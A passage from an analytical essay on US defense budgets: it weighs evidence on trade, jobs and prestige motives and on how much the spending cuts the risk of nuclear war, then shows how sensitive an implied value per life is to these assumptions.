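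The 22 percent is the closest of these figures to an incremental cost for the alliances. But it comes from an advocate of cutting them, and Egel and colleagues mention that other advocates expect smaller savings. Part of the money also buys safety for Americans, since the commitments are meant partly to prevent wars that the United States might otherwise have to join.

### Trade with allies

Supporters often reply that the alliances pay for themselves through trade. Egel and colleagues tested this claim in a study sponsored by the Air Force. They used a gravity model, a standard tool for predicting trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles to trade between them. To measure American commitment to a country or its region, they added the number of US troops there and the number of security treaties. Their data cover 177 countries and start in 1955. They compared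 each country with itself over time, and trade in one year with commitments five years earlier, to reduce the risk of mistaking a cause of commitments for an effect.

They estimate that cutting all overseas commitments in half would reduce US trade in goods outside North America by 18 percent, or $450 billion a year in 2015 dollars. They assume that trade in services would fall at the same rate, which brings the total loss of trade to $577 billion. If each dollar of lost trade lowers GDP by an estimated 85 cents, GDP would fall by $490 billion.

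In Senate testimony, Mastro (2025) attributed both the $577 billion trade loss and the $126 billion saving to the same 80 percent cut. In RAND's *Economic Benefits of U.S. Overseas Security Commitments Appear to Outweigh Costs* (2016), the saving comes from Posen's 80 percent cut, but the trade loss comes from a 50 percent cut. The study explains that an 80 percent cut is so far outside past experience that nobody could confidently estimate its effect on trade. A 50 percent cut would presumably save less than $126 billion, so the comparison understates how far the losses exceed the savings. Even after allowing for the boost to the economy from lower government spending, the estimated losses are three and a half times the gains.

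But the trade estimate itself is fragile. Egel and colleagues also ran the calculation separately for each kind of commitment, and got very different results:

| What the United States cuts by half | Change in yearly goods trade (billions of 2015 dollars) |
|---|---|
| All troops abroad | −218 |
| Air Force personnel | −351* |
| Army personnel | −148 |
| All security treaties | −427* |
| Treaties on financial aid and claims | −521 |
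| Treaties on equipment, construction and joint research | −403* |
| Treaties guaranteeing future cooperation, including alliances | +129 |
| Treaties on access to bases and airspace | +407 |

(An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.)

Cutting the category of treaties that includes alliances appears to raise trade, contrary to the argument, although the result is not statistically significant and may be noise. The clearest losses come from cutting equipment agreements, which countries may sign because they already do business together. This makes it hard to credit the $450 billion to American protection.

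The step from trade to GDP adds more uncertainty. The 0.85 comes from a study comparing countries that trade a lot with countries that trade less. The same study produced a figure of 1.97, which would raise the GDP loss to about $1.1 trillion. Neither figure was designed to predict what happens when a rich country scales back its alliances.

The calculation also leaves out trade that moves elsewhere. A company that loses a customer in one country may find another in the next. A later RAND study, *Does the U.S. Economy Benefit from U.S. Alliances and Forward Military Presence?*, used a new model to address this and found that alliances have a "modest but positive" effect on American economic welfare. According to RAND, earlier research had not established whether alliances lead to trade or the United States prefers to ally with countries it already trades with.

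In *NATO’S Hidden Dividend and the Avoidable Cost of U.S. Withdrawal*, Luck, Jackson and Shepotylo estimate that leaving NATO would cut American exports by 16.1 percent and GDP by 0.41 percent, or roughly $100 billion a year. (Their key findings list the fall in GDP as 4 percent, which looks like a slip because it would be more than $1 trillion.) Their scenario is narrower than halving every commitment, which may partly explain the gap between $100 billion and $490 billion. The later estimates make large trade benefits less likely but don't rule out moderate ones.

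### Jobs and industry

Base closures give some idea of how much local interests add to the budget. After a 1977 law made closures harder, the Pentagon closed almost no major domestic bases for a decade. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which bases to close and limited itself to accepting or rejecting the whole list. That commission and its successors closed 97 major bases in four rounds through 1995. GAO later put the savings at about $7 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the defense budget at the time.

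This is a rare case in which the effect of a change in political rules can be measured in money. But not all of the $7 billion should be attributed to local jobs, because the Cold War ended during the base-closure rounds and some of the bases had been useful until then. The figure also covers only bases. Contracts are harder to study because a legislator whose district already has a shipyard has good reason to join a committee that oversees the Navy. If the shipyard then gets more work, it is difficult to know whether the legislator brought it in or the Navy needed the ships.

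The effects on local economies are better documented. National military buildups send much more money to some states than to others. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used this variation in *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (2014) and found that an extra dollar of military purchases in a state raised its output by about $1.50 relative to other states. The whole country may gain much less, because taxpayers everywhere pay for the purchases. Mark Hooker and Michael Knetter studied counties that lost bases between 1971 and 1994 and found that the job losses were mostly limited to the positions that moved away, and that income per person barely changed on average. Voters and legislators, who act on what they believe a base is worth to a town, may therefore overestimate its value.

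*Rusty Guns and Buttery Soldiers* finds that when unemployment rises, members of NATO and the European Union shift defense money from equipment to personnel, often without hiring more people. Its main results cover 30 countries from 2004 to 2018. Higher unemployment doesn't increase the threat from an adversary, so the shift is hard to explain as a response to danger. Some of the shift may not be jobs policy, though, because a government short of money in a recession can postpone a tank order more easily than it can stop paying soldiers.

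A jobs motive can also change when a government buys equipment without changing how much it buys in the long run. *The Economic Benefits of a Strong US Military, Forward Presence, & International Alliances* (Strain, 2025) recommends that in a deep recession the Pentagon buy equipment early if it would have needed it anyway. That year's budget would then look like a response to a threat when it was partly a response to unemployment, and later budgets would be smaller than the threat seemed to warrant.

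Military research brings civilian gains on top of employment. Strain describes work by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, who used data on industries across developed countries and on French firms. They found that government defense research increases private research rather than displacing it. A 10 percent increase in defense research led to about 5 percent more privately funded research. They estimate that the $3 billion the US government spent on aerospace research in 2002 generated another $1.9 billion of private spending. They also found that defense research raises productivity growth, but only modestly.

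### Prestige

Prestige is the hardest of these motives to test, since a weapon that impresses people usually does so because it is powerful. Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) takes up the problem by applying to states the economist Thorstein Veblen's argument that people buy some things because they are expensive and others can see them. Aircraft carriers are one of its main cases.

If prestige matters, we would expect some governments to buy aircraft carriers that they can't use well. A navy usually needs about three carriers to keep one at sea constantly, because the others are in repair or training, yet several countries have bought only one. Thailand's carrier, the *Chakri Naruebet*, entered service in 1997 and has spent much of its time in port. Its jets were retired in 2006, and it has since operated with helicopters. Such a ship is difficult to justify by the battles it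 might win. But Thailand has also used it for disaster relief, and the government may have planned to fly jets from it for decades and then run short of money. The ship is suggestive evidence of a prestige motive, but it doesn't show how much of the price was for prestige.

The evidence that the United States buys weapons for prestige is even weaker. Its aircraft carriers have fought in most of its wars since 1945, so their usefulness could explain the purchases on its own. Better evidence might be a decision to buy the more impressive of two weapons even though it is worse at the job. Critics said the Air Force did this when it preferred faster planes to the A-10, but officers could sincerely have believed that the faster planes were more likely to survive.

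Status may also bring material rewards, which makes it harder to separate from other motives. Sandler and Murdoch note that a country with nuclear weapons can win concessions from the allies it protects. Strain describes research by Carolin Pflueger and Pierre Yared, who found that militarily dominant countries borrow at lower interest rates. Britain could borrow at lower rates than the United States before the First World War, but the United States could borrow at lower rates afterward. Much else changed in those years, including Britain's debts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of military strength. If the effect is real, a government might pay for military standing partly to save on interest.

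### When a benefit is a reason

A program can provide a benefit that had nothing to do with the decision to fund it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, contributed to the internet and the computer mouse. According to Strain, creating commercial technology is not DARPA's purpose, and hardly anyone who approved the early grants could have foreseen online shopping. Charging part of DARPA's budget to the civilian economy would allocate the cost according to benefits, but it wouldn't show what officials meant to fund.

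The size of a benefit doesn't show how much of the defense budget was spent to obtain it, because a benefit can be larger than the whole budget and still have had little influence on how large the budget was. Egel and colleagues give defense spending as 3.2 percent of GDP, which was about $576 billion, and estimate $490 billion in economic benefits. If an analyst counted that $490 billion as the part of the budget spent on trade, only $86 billion would be left for everything else, including nuclear deterrence and the defense of the United States.

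Asking what the government would have done without the benefit is more informative. Suppose a program costs 10, and the government thinks its deterrence is worth 12 and its jobs worth 3. It would have bought the program for deterrence alone, so dropping the jobs would save nothing. Now suppose the deterrence is worth only 8. The government still buys the program, because the total is 11, but it wouldn't have done so without the jobs. The budget shows 10 in both cases, so someone who read the price as what the government would pay for deterrence would overstate it in the second case, where the true figure is 8.

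Defense budgets are hard to divide by motive because legislators support the same spending for different reasons. One senator may vote for a bomber to deter China and another because a factory in their state makes its wings. If the bill needs both votes, both reasons are necessary, and the price they agreed on doesn't show how much either senator would have spent alone.

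## How much does the spending reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Even if everyone agreed that the United States spends exactly $95 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, they still wouldn't know how much the spending reduces the risk. That reduction is the probability of a catastrophe without the spending minus the probability with it. Forecasters can try to estimate the probability with the spending, because they live in a world that has it, but nobody can observe a world without it.

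Strain, who wants a larger defense budget, acknowledges that it is hard to value "a major war that never happened". In his illustration, a weak military leaves a 10 percent chance each year of a conflict that shrinks the economy by a tenth, and a strong military lowers that chance to 2 percent. Strain calculates the expected loss under each military but doesn't subtract one from the other. The difference, an average of 0.8 percent of GDP a year, is the benefit of the stronger military. That figure depends on the assumed 10 percent. If the chance with a weak military were 3 percent, the benefit would be only 0.1 percent of GDP. Strain also cites a study of 36 countries that puts the yearly chance of an economic collapse of at least 10 percent, from any cause, at 4 percent. But those countries generally had armed forces, so the study can't show what would happen without them.

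### What a long peace can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and it is tempting to credit the money spent on deterrence. But that record fits very different views of the spending. The risks in this table are invented:

| View of the spending | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Chance of 80 years of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
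| It deters | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 67% |
| It makes no difference | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 67% |
| It provokes | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.3 | 67% |

The chance of 80 peaceful years depends only on the risk with the spending, which is the same in every row. Someone who thought the three views equally likely in 1945 should therefore still think so today. The long peace is good evidence that the risk with the spending has not been very high, since at 5 percent a year the chance of 80 peaceful years would have been less than 2 percent. It provides no evidence about the risk without the spending.

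During the Cold War, scholars disagreed about whether military preparations were preventing a war between the superpowers. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who held that war between the United States and Russia was very unlikely "precisely because" of both sides' military planning and deployments, along with the fear of escalation. Mueller thought that leaders who remembered the Second World War, and were mostly content with what they had, would have avoided another one even without nuclear weapons. Both explanations fit the decades of peace. Mueller's argument leaves a role for conventional forces, because the prospect of another world war would frighten an attacker less if the other side had disarmed.

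### The odds that forecasters give

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war vary enormously. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applies industrial risk assessment to nuclear deterrence, compares a failure rate of 1 percent per year with one of 1 in 100 million per year, about the chance of an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction. At 1 percent, a child born today would have less than an even chance of living a full life without a nuclear war. Hellman argues that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still help people decide whether the risk is acceptable. But an error that large would make the estimate nearly useless for calculating the cost of each unit of risk a defense budget removes.

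In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that escalates. He estimated that the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. A risk of 1 percent a year leaves about an even chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one doesn't refute his estimate.

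More recent forecasts are lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 1 percent. These work out to roughly 0.25 percent and 0.05 percent a year. Part of the gap with Lundgren's estimate comes from the 10 million threshold, which excludes nuclear wars that kill fewer people.

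The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) sounds much more alarming, but it reports the share of experts who expected a catastrophe, not the probability of one. About 40 percent of the experts it surveyed expected a world war within ten years, and 48 percent expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 45 percent, none of them should have said they expected one.

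None of these forecasters gave separate odds for a smaller American defense budget. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask how much certain policies, such as better crisis communications between nuclear powers, would lower the risk. That is the right kind of question because it compares the risk with and without a policy, and someone could ask it about defense spending. The question would need to specify how the budget was cut, since a cut that the United States negotiated with China might have a very different effect from one it made alone.

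A statistical model could in principle supply the missing forecast. RAND's *Helping Defense Planners Make More Informed Forecasts* describes a model that predicts armed conflict from factors such as the relative strength of regional and major powers, economic ties and territorial disputes. An analyst could lower American strength in the model and rerun it. But the model is based on historical patterns, which show what conditions accompanied past wars, not necessarily what caused them.

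### Evidence from treaties, troops and nuclear weapons

Researchers usually test whether military commitments prevent attacks by comparing countries that have such commitments with countries that don't. The main difficulty is that governments make commitments where they see danger. Suppose an ally on a hostile border has a 20 percent chance of attack per decade without American troops and a 10 percent chance with them. Another ally, far from any enemy, has no American troops and a 2 percent chance. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that troops make an attack five times as likely, even though they halved the first ally's risk. The comparison can also overstate the protection that commitments provide, because a government may avoid promising to defend countries that it expects to drag it into a war.

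Some of the better evidence concerns defense pacts. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) estimates that, from 1816 to 1944, a potential attacker was roughly a quarter less likely to start a militarized dispute (a threat, display or use of force) when the target had an ally pledged to defend it. Jesse Johnson and Leeds's *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011) extended the research to 2001 and again found that countries with such allies were less likely to become targets. This is useful evidence that promises deter, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the promise and how much from the forces behind it. Most of these disputes also ended far short of a catastrophe.

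The most detailed studies of American troops abroad come from RAND. In *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues used data on the number and location of troops since the Second World War. They found that a large American presence was associated with a lower likelihood of war between states, although troops inside a country were associated with more disputes short of war.

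*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) divides troops by type. It also models where the United States stations its forces, to reduce the problem that troops go where danger is greatest. It finds the clearest signs of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, in countries near the threatened ally. It finds little or no evidence of deterrence for air and naval forces. Light ground forces inside the ally's own borders were associated with more disputes but not more wars, and that result depends heavily on Japan.

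This finding makes it harder to credit the budget as a whole, because the Navy and the Air Force together received almost three times as much as the Army in fiscal 2026. But a carrier can leave a region within days, so its effect is hard to match with any particular dispute, and the most mobile forces may deter attacks in many places at once. The Army also sponsored the study. Frederick and colleagues say they can't establish that the heavy forces caused the reduction, though the pattern remained when they changed their statistical assumptions.

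In the same study, about two-thirds of all international crises since 1946 escalated to major clashes or war, compared with little more than a quarter of those in which the United States sent forces. None of the crises to which it sent ground forces escalated. If deployments caused the whole difference, they prevented escalation in about ten of roughly two dozen cases. But presidents may have sent troops mainly when they thought an adversary would back down, or when they had time to send them. The deployments also did not measurably help the threatened country get what it wanted.

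Frederick and colleagues studied two cases closely. In 1961 the United States reinforced West Berlin and planned a larger long-term force in Europe, which seems to have helped convince Soviet leaders of the American commitment. In 1994 the United States rushed forces to the Persian Gulf when Iraq threatened Kuwait. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared ground troops more than air strikes because only ground troops could overthrow it. Evidence about what an adversary was thinking is more convincing than a correlation, but it is available for very few crises.

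The evidence on nuclear weapons is even thinner. Steward (2017), an Air Force officer, compared the share of countries that had nuclear weapons each year with the share of that year's wars that involved those countries, and concluded that nuclear weapons deter better than conventional forces alone. The comparison doesn't account for other differences between nuclear states and the rest, such as wealth and alliances. Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) adjusted for several such differences and found that two nuclear-armed countries were much less likely to fight a war with each other, though more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) reexamined the question and found no significant difference in wars or smaller clashes. Few pairs of countries both have nuclear weapons, and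 researchers usually count only one war between such a pair, the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, so a result can change depending on how a study treats that war.

These studies measure treaties, troops and warheads rather than spending. An analyst with a perfect estimate of what an armored brigade in Poland deters still would not know what another $10 billion for the Pentagon would do.

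### Ravenal's probabilities

In 1991 Earl Ravenal, who had divided the defense budget by region, made a rare attempt to weigh it against the odds of war. According to Delucchi and Murphy, he speculated that each decade carried a 10 percent chance of a conventional war half as expensive as Vietnam and a 0.25 percent chance of a nuclear war that would cost a quarter of national output. Vietnam had cost about $1,050 billion in 1991 dollars, so the expected cost of the conventional war was 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,050 billion, which is $52.5 billion per decade, or about $5.3 billion a year. For the nuclear war, he added up ten years of output, with growth and inflation, and got $79 trillion. A quarter of that, multiplied by 0.25 percent, is about $49 billion per decade, or about $5 billion a year. The two expected costs total about $10 billion a year, compared with a defense budget of $278 billion.

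Ravenal described the $10 billion as a cost. It doesn't measure the benefit of the defense budget, because he gave no odds for a country that spent less. He was a fellow of the Cato Institute, which favors a less interventionist foreign policy. Cato's *The 1998 Defense Budget* proposed cutting the budget from $243 billion to $154 billion by giving up commitments to allies while keeping a smaller nuclear force. Ravenal's probabilities don't show whether such a cut would raise or lower the odds of war. It would lower them if America's wars come from its commitments, and raise them if the commitments prevent wars.

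His figures show that the size of the loss can matter as much as the probability. A conventional war of the size he considered would cost about $53 billion a year even if one were certain to happen every decade. That is about a quarter of the $215 billion he assigned to conventional forces, so those forces could not pay for themselves by preventing such wars alone. To justify their cost, they would have to prevent worse wars, or losses that he didn't count. In his estimate for nuclear war, for example, he included lost output but put no value on the people killed.

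### When spending adds to the danger

A government usually sees its own weapons as defensive and its rival's as a threat. If each side responds to the other's purchases with more of its own, both can end up poorer and less safe. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries, and Paul Diehl found a much weaker connection after changing the method. As with troops abroad, an arms race can also come before a war without causing it, because countries that expect a war buy weapons for it.

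Kavanagh, who co-wrote RAND's study of troop presence, applies this concern to China. The United States has spent heavily on the rivalry, yet China's forces are growing faster and operating more widely in Asia. She thinks it "seems equally likely" that American spending has sped up the Chinese buildup and made war more likely. She thinks a "cold peace" would probably lower the risk of war by leaving fewer chances for miscalculation. These are judgments, and she doesn't calculate how much of China's buildup is a response to American spending. With its economy growing so quickly, China would probably have bought more weapons anyway.

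Deterrence theorists reasonably reply that deterrence aims to prevent an attack, not a buildup. China has not invaded Taiwan, and its leaders may be arming because American forces have made an invasion too dangerous for now. But they might not have invaded even without those forces. Others say that the United States has not spent enough. Kavanagh answers that they should first show that the money spent so far has helped. Her demand is reasonable, because otherwise supporters could use any Chinese behavior to justify a larger budget, citing restraint as evidence that the spending works and aggression as evidence that more is needed.

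Kavanagh points out that arms races can also make a war deadlier. She cites simulations of a war over Taiwan that end with tens of thousands of deaths, and an estimate that such a war would cost at least $10 trillion. If a buildup halved the chance of war but tripled the number of people who would die in one, the expected number of deaths would rise by half.

Allies are another possible source of danger. Cato Institute's *Do US Bases Overseas Create Peace?* argues that American protection encourages "reckless driving" by allies, who take risks because they expect help. *The Effect of US Troop Deployment on Host States’ Foreign Policy* predicts that countries hosting more American troops will start more disputes, but that fewer countries will start disputes with them. Strain believes that alliances restrain allies as well as adversaries. Johnson and Leeds found that countries with defense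 pacts were no more likely than others to start disputes, which is some evidence against the Cato Institute's argument.

Bolder allies might even make war less likely. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) models a challenger that decides whether to threaten a target country, which then decides whether to fight or give in. Suppose, with invented figures, that the challenger demands half of a territory worth 100. If they fight, the challenger has a 30 percent chance of taking all of it but suffers war losses worth 80, so it ends up 50 worse off on average. The target loses 50 if it gives in. If it fights, it loses an average of 30 in territory plus its own war losses, so it will fight only if those are below 20. The challenger doesn't know what they would be but thinks any figure from 0 to 50 is equally likely, so it puts the chance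 of a fight at 40 percent. Its average gain from the threat is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, so it makes the threat.

Now suppose an ally promises the target aid worth 10 if there is a war. The target will then fight if its losses from war would be less than 30, which raises the chance that it fights a threat to 60 percent. Making the threat would leave the challenger 10 worse off on average, so it makes no threat and there is no war. But if the challenger would lose only 50 in a war instead of 80, it would still gain 8 on average by making the threat, and the ally's promise would raise the chance of war from 40 to 60 percent. Whether protecting an ally prevents war therefore depends on how much the adversary expects to lose in one, which is among the hardest things for an outsider to measure.

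A nuclear arsenal may deter a deliberate attack, but it also creates a risk of accidental war, in which a country launches missiles in response to a false alarm. Spending on reliable warning systems can reduce that risk, while spending on missiles that a president must launch quickly or lose can increase it. The total for nuclear forces includes both kinds of spending.

### How wide the range is

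The risk reduction depends on the current risk of war and on how that risk would change without the spending. The table combines three estimates of the current yearly risk of nuclear war with four assumptions about the risk without the spending. The entries are percentage points of risk removed per year:

| Risk without the spending | Current risk 0.05% | Current risk 0.25% | Current risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
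| Five times as high | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Twice as high | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth lower | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

The three current risks correspond roughly to the estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters, its experts, and Lundgren. The assumptions in the rows have much less evidence behind them. If the risk would double without the spending, then the spending halves it. That is a larger effect than Leeds estimated for defense pacts, but smaller than the difference Frederick and colleagues found in crises. Both studies measured smaller conflicts, and nobody has shown that the effect is similar for nuclear war.

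The top right entry, 4 percentage points a year, is probably near the upper limit. It implies a yearly risk of 5 percent without the spending. World wars began at a rate of a little over 4 percent a year between 1900 and 1945, so nuclear wars would have to break out slightly more often than world wars did then. The comparison is uncertain because the countries that fought those wars were heavily armed.

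The largest positive entry is 80 times the smallest, and the evidence doesn't rule out zero or a negative number. How plausible those are depends on how much spending is being assessed. The United States could hardly abolish its armed forces without making some war more likely. But it is much more plausible that the last tenth of the budget has no effect on the risk of nuclear war, or that a particular weapon increases it, for example by convincing an adversary that it must strike first or lose its own missiles.

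## How much does an implied value per life depend on these choices?

Once an analyst has chosen a mission share and estimated the risk reduction, calculating an implied value per life takes one line of arithmetic:

implied value per life = (share of budget × budget) ÷ (risk reduction × deaths if the catastrophe occurs)

The implied value per life is the amount the government spends each year on preventing the catastrophe, divided by the number of deaths that this spending averts in an average year.

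The risks and death tolls in this example are invented. One analyst counts the $95 billion a year that CBO expects nuclear forces to cost, and thinks the forces lower the chance of a nuclear war by 1 percentage point a year. If that war would kill 100 million people, the forces avert an average of 1 million deaths a year, at $95,000 each. Another analyst attributes the Pentagon's whole budget, about $1 trillion, to preventing a great-power war, and thinks it lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points a year. If that war would kill 10 million people, the budget averts an average of 1,000 deaths a year, at $1 billion each. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, is about 150 times the first analyst's cost per death averted and a seventieth of the second's.

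The two answers differ by a factor of about 10,500, because the budget share differs by a factor of 10.5, the deaths by 10 and the risk reduction by 100. The formula only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold error in any term changes the answer tenfold, and three such errors that all raise or all lower the answer change it a thousandfold.

For nuclear war, the risk reduction is the most uncertain input. The low and high mission shares, $67 billion and $380 billion, differ by less than a factor of six, while the positive risk reductions in the previous section differ by a factor of 80. Agreeing on the accounting would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. If the spending doesn't change the risk at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no value per life.

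When the risk reduction is uncertain, the correct cost per expected death averted is the total cost divided by the average number of deaths averted, not the average of the implied values. Suppose that 1 point and 0.01 points seem equally likely for nuclear forces. The forces would avert an average of 505,000 deaths a year, and $95 billion divided by 505,000 is about $188,000. Averaging the two implied values, $95,000 and $9.5 million, gives $4.8 million, which is too high because it gives too much weight to the case in which the forces achieve very little.

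### Matching the money to the catastrophe

The table gives some intermediate cases. The risk reductions are again invented.

| Spending and catastrophe | Billions of dollars a year | Risk reduction (points a year) | Deaths if it occurs | Average deaths averted a year | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces, nuclear war | 95 | 1 | 100 million | 1,000,000 | $95,000 |
| Nuclear forces, nuclear war | 95 | 0.1 | 100 million | 100,000 | $950,000 |
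| Nuclear forces, nuclear war | 95 | 0.01 | 100 million | 10,000 | $9.5 million |
| Nuclear forces and competition with China, nuclear war | 380 | 0.2 | 100 million | 200,000 | $1.9 million |
| Competition with China, war over Taiwan | 260 | 1 | 50,000 | 500 | $520 million |
| Whole budget, great-power war | 1,000 | 1 | 100 million | 1,000,000 | $1 million |
| Whole budget, great-power war | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 million | 10,000 | $100 million |
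| Whole budget, great-power war | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 million | 1,000 | $1 billion |

Each row compares the present with a different alternative, so its spending and its risk reduction have to cover the same forces. In the alternative for the nuclear rows, the United States gives up its nuclear weapons but keeps its other forces, so the risk reduction is only what the nuclear weapons add. In the alternative for the $380 billion row, it also gives up its conventional competition with China, so the risk reduction should be larger. Raising the spending to $380 billion but leaving the risk reduction at 0.1 points would give an implied value of $3.8 million, which would be right only if the extra $285 billion did nothing to prevent nuclear war. Even the $1.9 million is too high, because some of the $285 billion prevents conventional wars whose deaths are not counted in the row.

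In the rows for the whole budget, the alternative is having no armed forces at all. Anyone who charges $1 trillion to a catastrophe should therefore count the deaths from every kind of war that the forces prevent. Dividing the $1 trillion by only the million deaths that nuclear forces avert would give $1 million per life instead of $95,000. The two views in the opening illustration are also inconsistent unless the other forces add almost as much danger as the nuclear forces remove. The whole budget includes the nuclear forces, so if they remove 1 point of risk, the budget can't otherwise remove just 0.01 points.

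The spending and the averted deaths also have to cover the same period. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) makes this point about tsunamis. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average is 2,500 deaths a year, which is the figure to compare with a year's spending on protection. Dividing CBO's ten-year total of $946 billion by one year's averted deaths would give a value per life ten times too high.

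Even when everything seems to match, one budget can guard against several versions of a catastrophe. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of a book by Posner, puts spending to assess and avoid the danger from asteroids at about $4 million a year. An asteroid 10 kilometers wide might have killed all 6 billion people then alive. At the longest interval scientists expected between such impacts, about 100 million years, that averages 60 deaths a year. If the $4 million had removed that whole risk, it would have cost about $67,000 per life. A two-kilometer asteroid would have killed 1.5 billion people, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 250,000. That averages 6,000 deaths a year, or about $670 per life if the same money had removed that risk instead. It would be odd to read either number as what anyone thought a life was worth, because nobody was yet working on a way to deflect an asteroid, and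 the $4 million may not have reduced the risk at all.

### The average life and the last dollar

Even if every input were known exactly, the formula would give the average cost of averting a death, which can be far from what a government would pay to avert one more. Suppose the first $60 billion spent on nuclear forces lowers the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, and the remaining $35 billion lowers it by 0.1. With 100 million lives at stake, the first $60 billion averts deaths at about $67,000 each and the rest at $350,000 each, for an average of $95,000. The last $1 billion might lower the risk by only 0.001 points, averting 1,000 expected deaths at $1 million each. If the government knew this and stopped spending when averting another death was no longer worth the cost, it would value a life at about $1 million, more than ten times the average.

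If saving lives were the only benefit, the average cost per death averted would set a lower limit on the value the government places on a life. A government that willingly pays $95,000 to avert a death might have been willing to pay much more. So an implied value of $95,000 could be consistent with the $14.2 million used for road safety, because nuclear deterrence may be a cheap way to avert deaths.

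Posner, a federal judge who wrote widely on economics, reversed this arithmetic by assuming a value of life and solving for the probability of a catastrophe. In a talk described in Reason magazine, he put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, which implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher.

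His calculation shows that we can't infer both a probability and a value of life from spending alone. A government that spends $95 billion a year on nuclear forces might value each life at $95,000 and believe it is reducing the risk by 1 percentage point, or value each life at $9.5 million and believe it is reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The relevant risk reduction is the one officials believed in when they set the budget, which may be very different from the true one.

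Parson's objection is that Posner compared total spending with the total loss, when a careful government would look at what the last dollar achieves. Suppose that spending E leaves a yearly risk P:

P = k ÷ Eᵃ

Here k is a constant, and a is roughly the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost L, the best budget is the one that makes E + P × L as small as possible, which happens when

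E = a × P × L

Posner's method leaves out *a*, so it works as a guide to the right budget only when *a* is 1. Parson is fairly tolerant of this because Posner used the method only for rough comparisons between numbers that were very far apart.

The same condition implies that we can infer little about the value of life from a budget, because the result depends on a, which nobody has measured for nuclear war. If deaths are the only loss, a careful government's implied value per life is E ÷ (a × P × deaths). With $95 billion of spending, a remaining risk of 0.25 percent a year and 100 million deaths, that is $380,000 if a is 1, $3.8 million if a is 0.1, and $38 million if a is 0.01.

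Parson also describes two extreme cases. If nothing can lower the risk of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however terrible it would be. If a cheap measure would eliminate the risk, the right amount is small. A small budget is therefore poor evidence that a government cares little about a danger, and a large one may only mean that the danger is expensive to reduce.

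### How budgets get their size

All of this assumes that the government weighs the cost of saving one more life against the benefit. Such a government would move money from expensive ways of saving lives to cheaper ones until saving one more life cost the same everywhere. Congress instead bargains over last year's figures and freezes them when it can't agree, as it did at the start of this fiscal year. If new research during a freeze doubled the estimated risk reduction from nuclear forces, the implied value per life would fall by half, even though no legislator had reconsidered anything.

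The formula also attributes the whole cost to averting deaths. In the table, competition with China costs $520 million for each death averted in a war over Taiwan. But Kavanagh cites an estimate that such a war would cost at least $10 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of war by 1 percentage point would also avert an average economic loss of at least $100 billion a year. Subtracting $100 billion from the $260 billion cost leaves $160 billion, or $320 million per life. If the spending lowered the chance by 2.6 points, the economic benefit would cover the whole cost, and we could not infer a value per life from the budget.

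The implied value per life also depends on whose deaths are counted. If 30 million of the 100 million people killed in a nuclear war were Americans, counting only American deaths would raise the value from $95,000 to about $317,000. It is hard to tell from a budget whether Congress was counting only Americans, and legislators probably disagree. For catastrophes that could end humanity, the count could also include people who would never be born. Posner doubled the death toll of the largest asteroid strike to allow for them, which would halve the implied value per life.

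### Values inferred from narrower decisions

Economists have had more success inferring values from smaller government decisions. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) set out a method for inferring a rule that would explain an agency's choices. In a second article with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes, and tested how the agency weighed indirect costs and benefits and whether politics influenced it.

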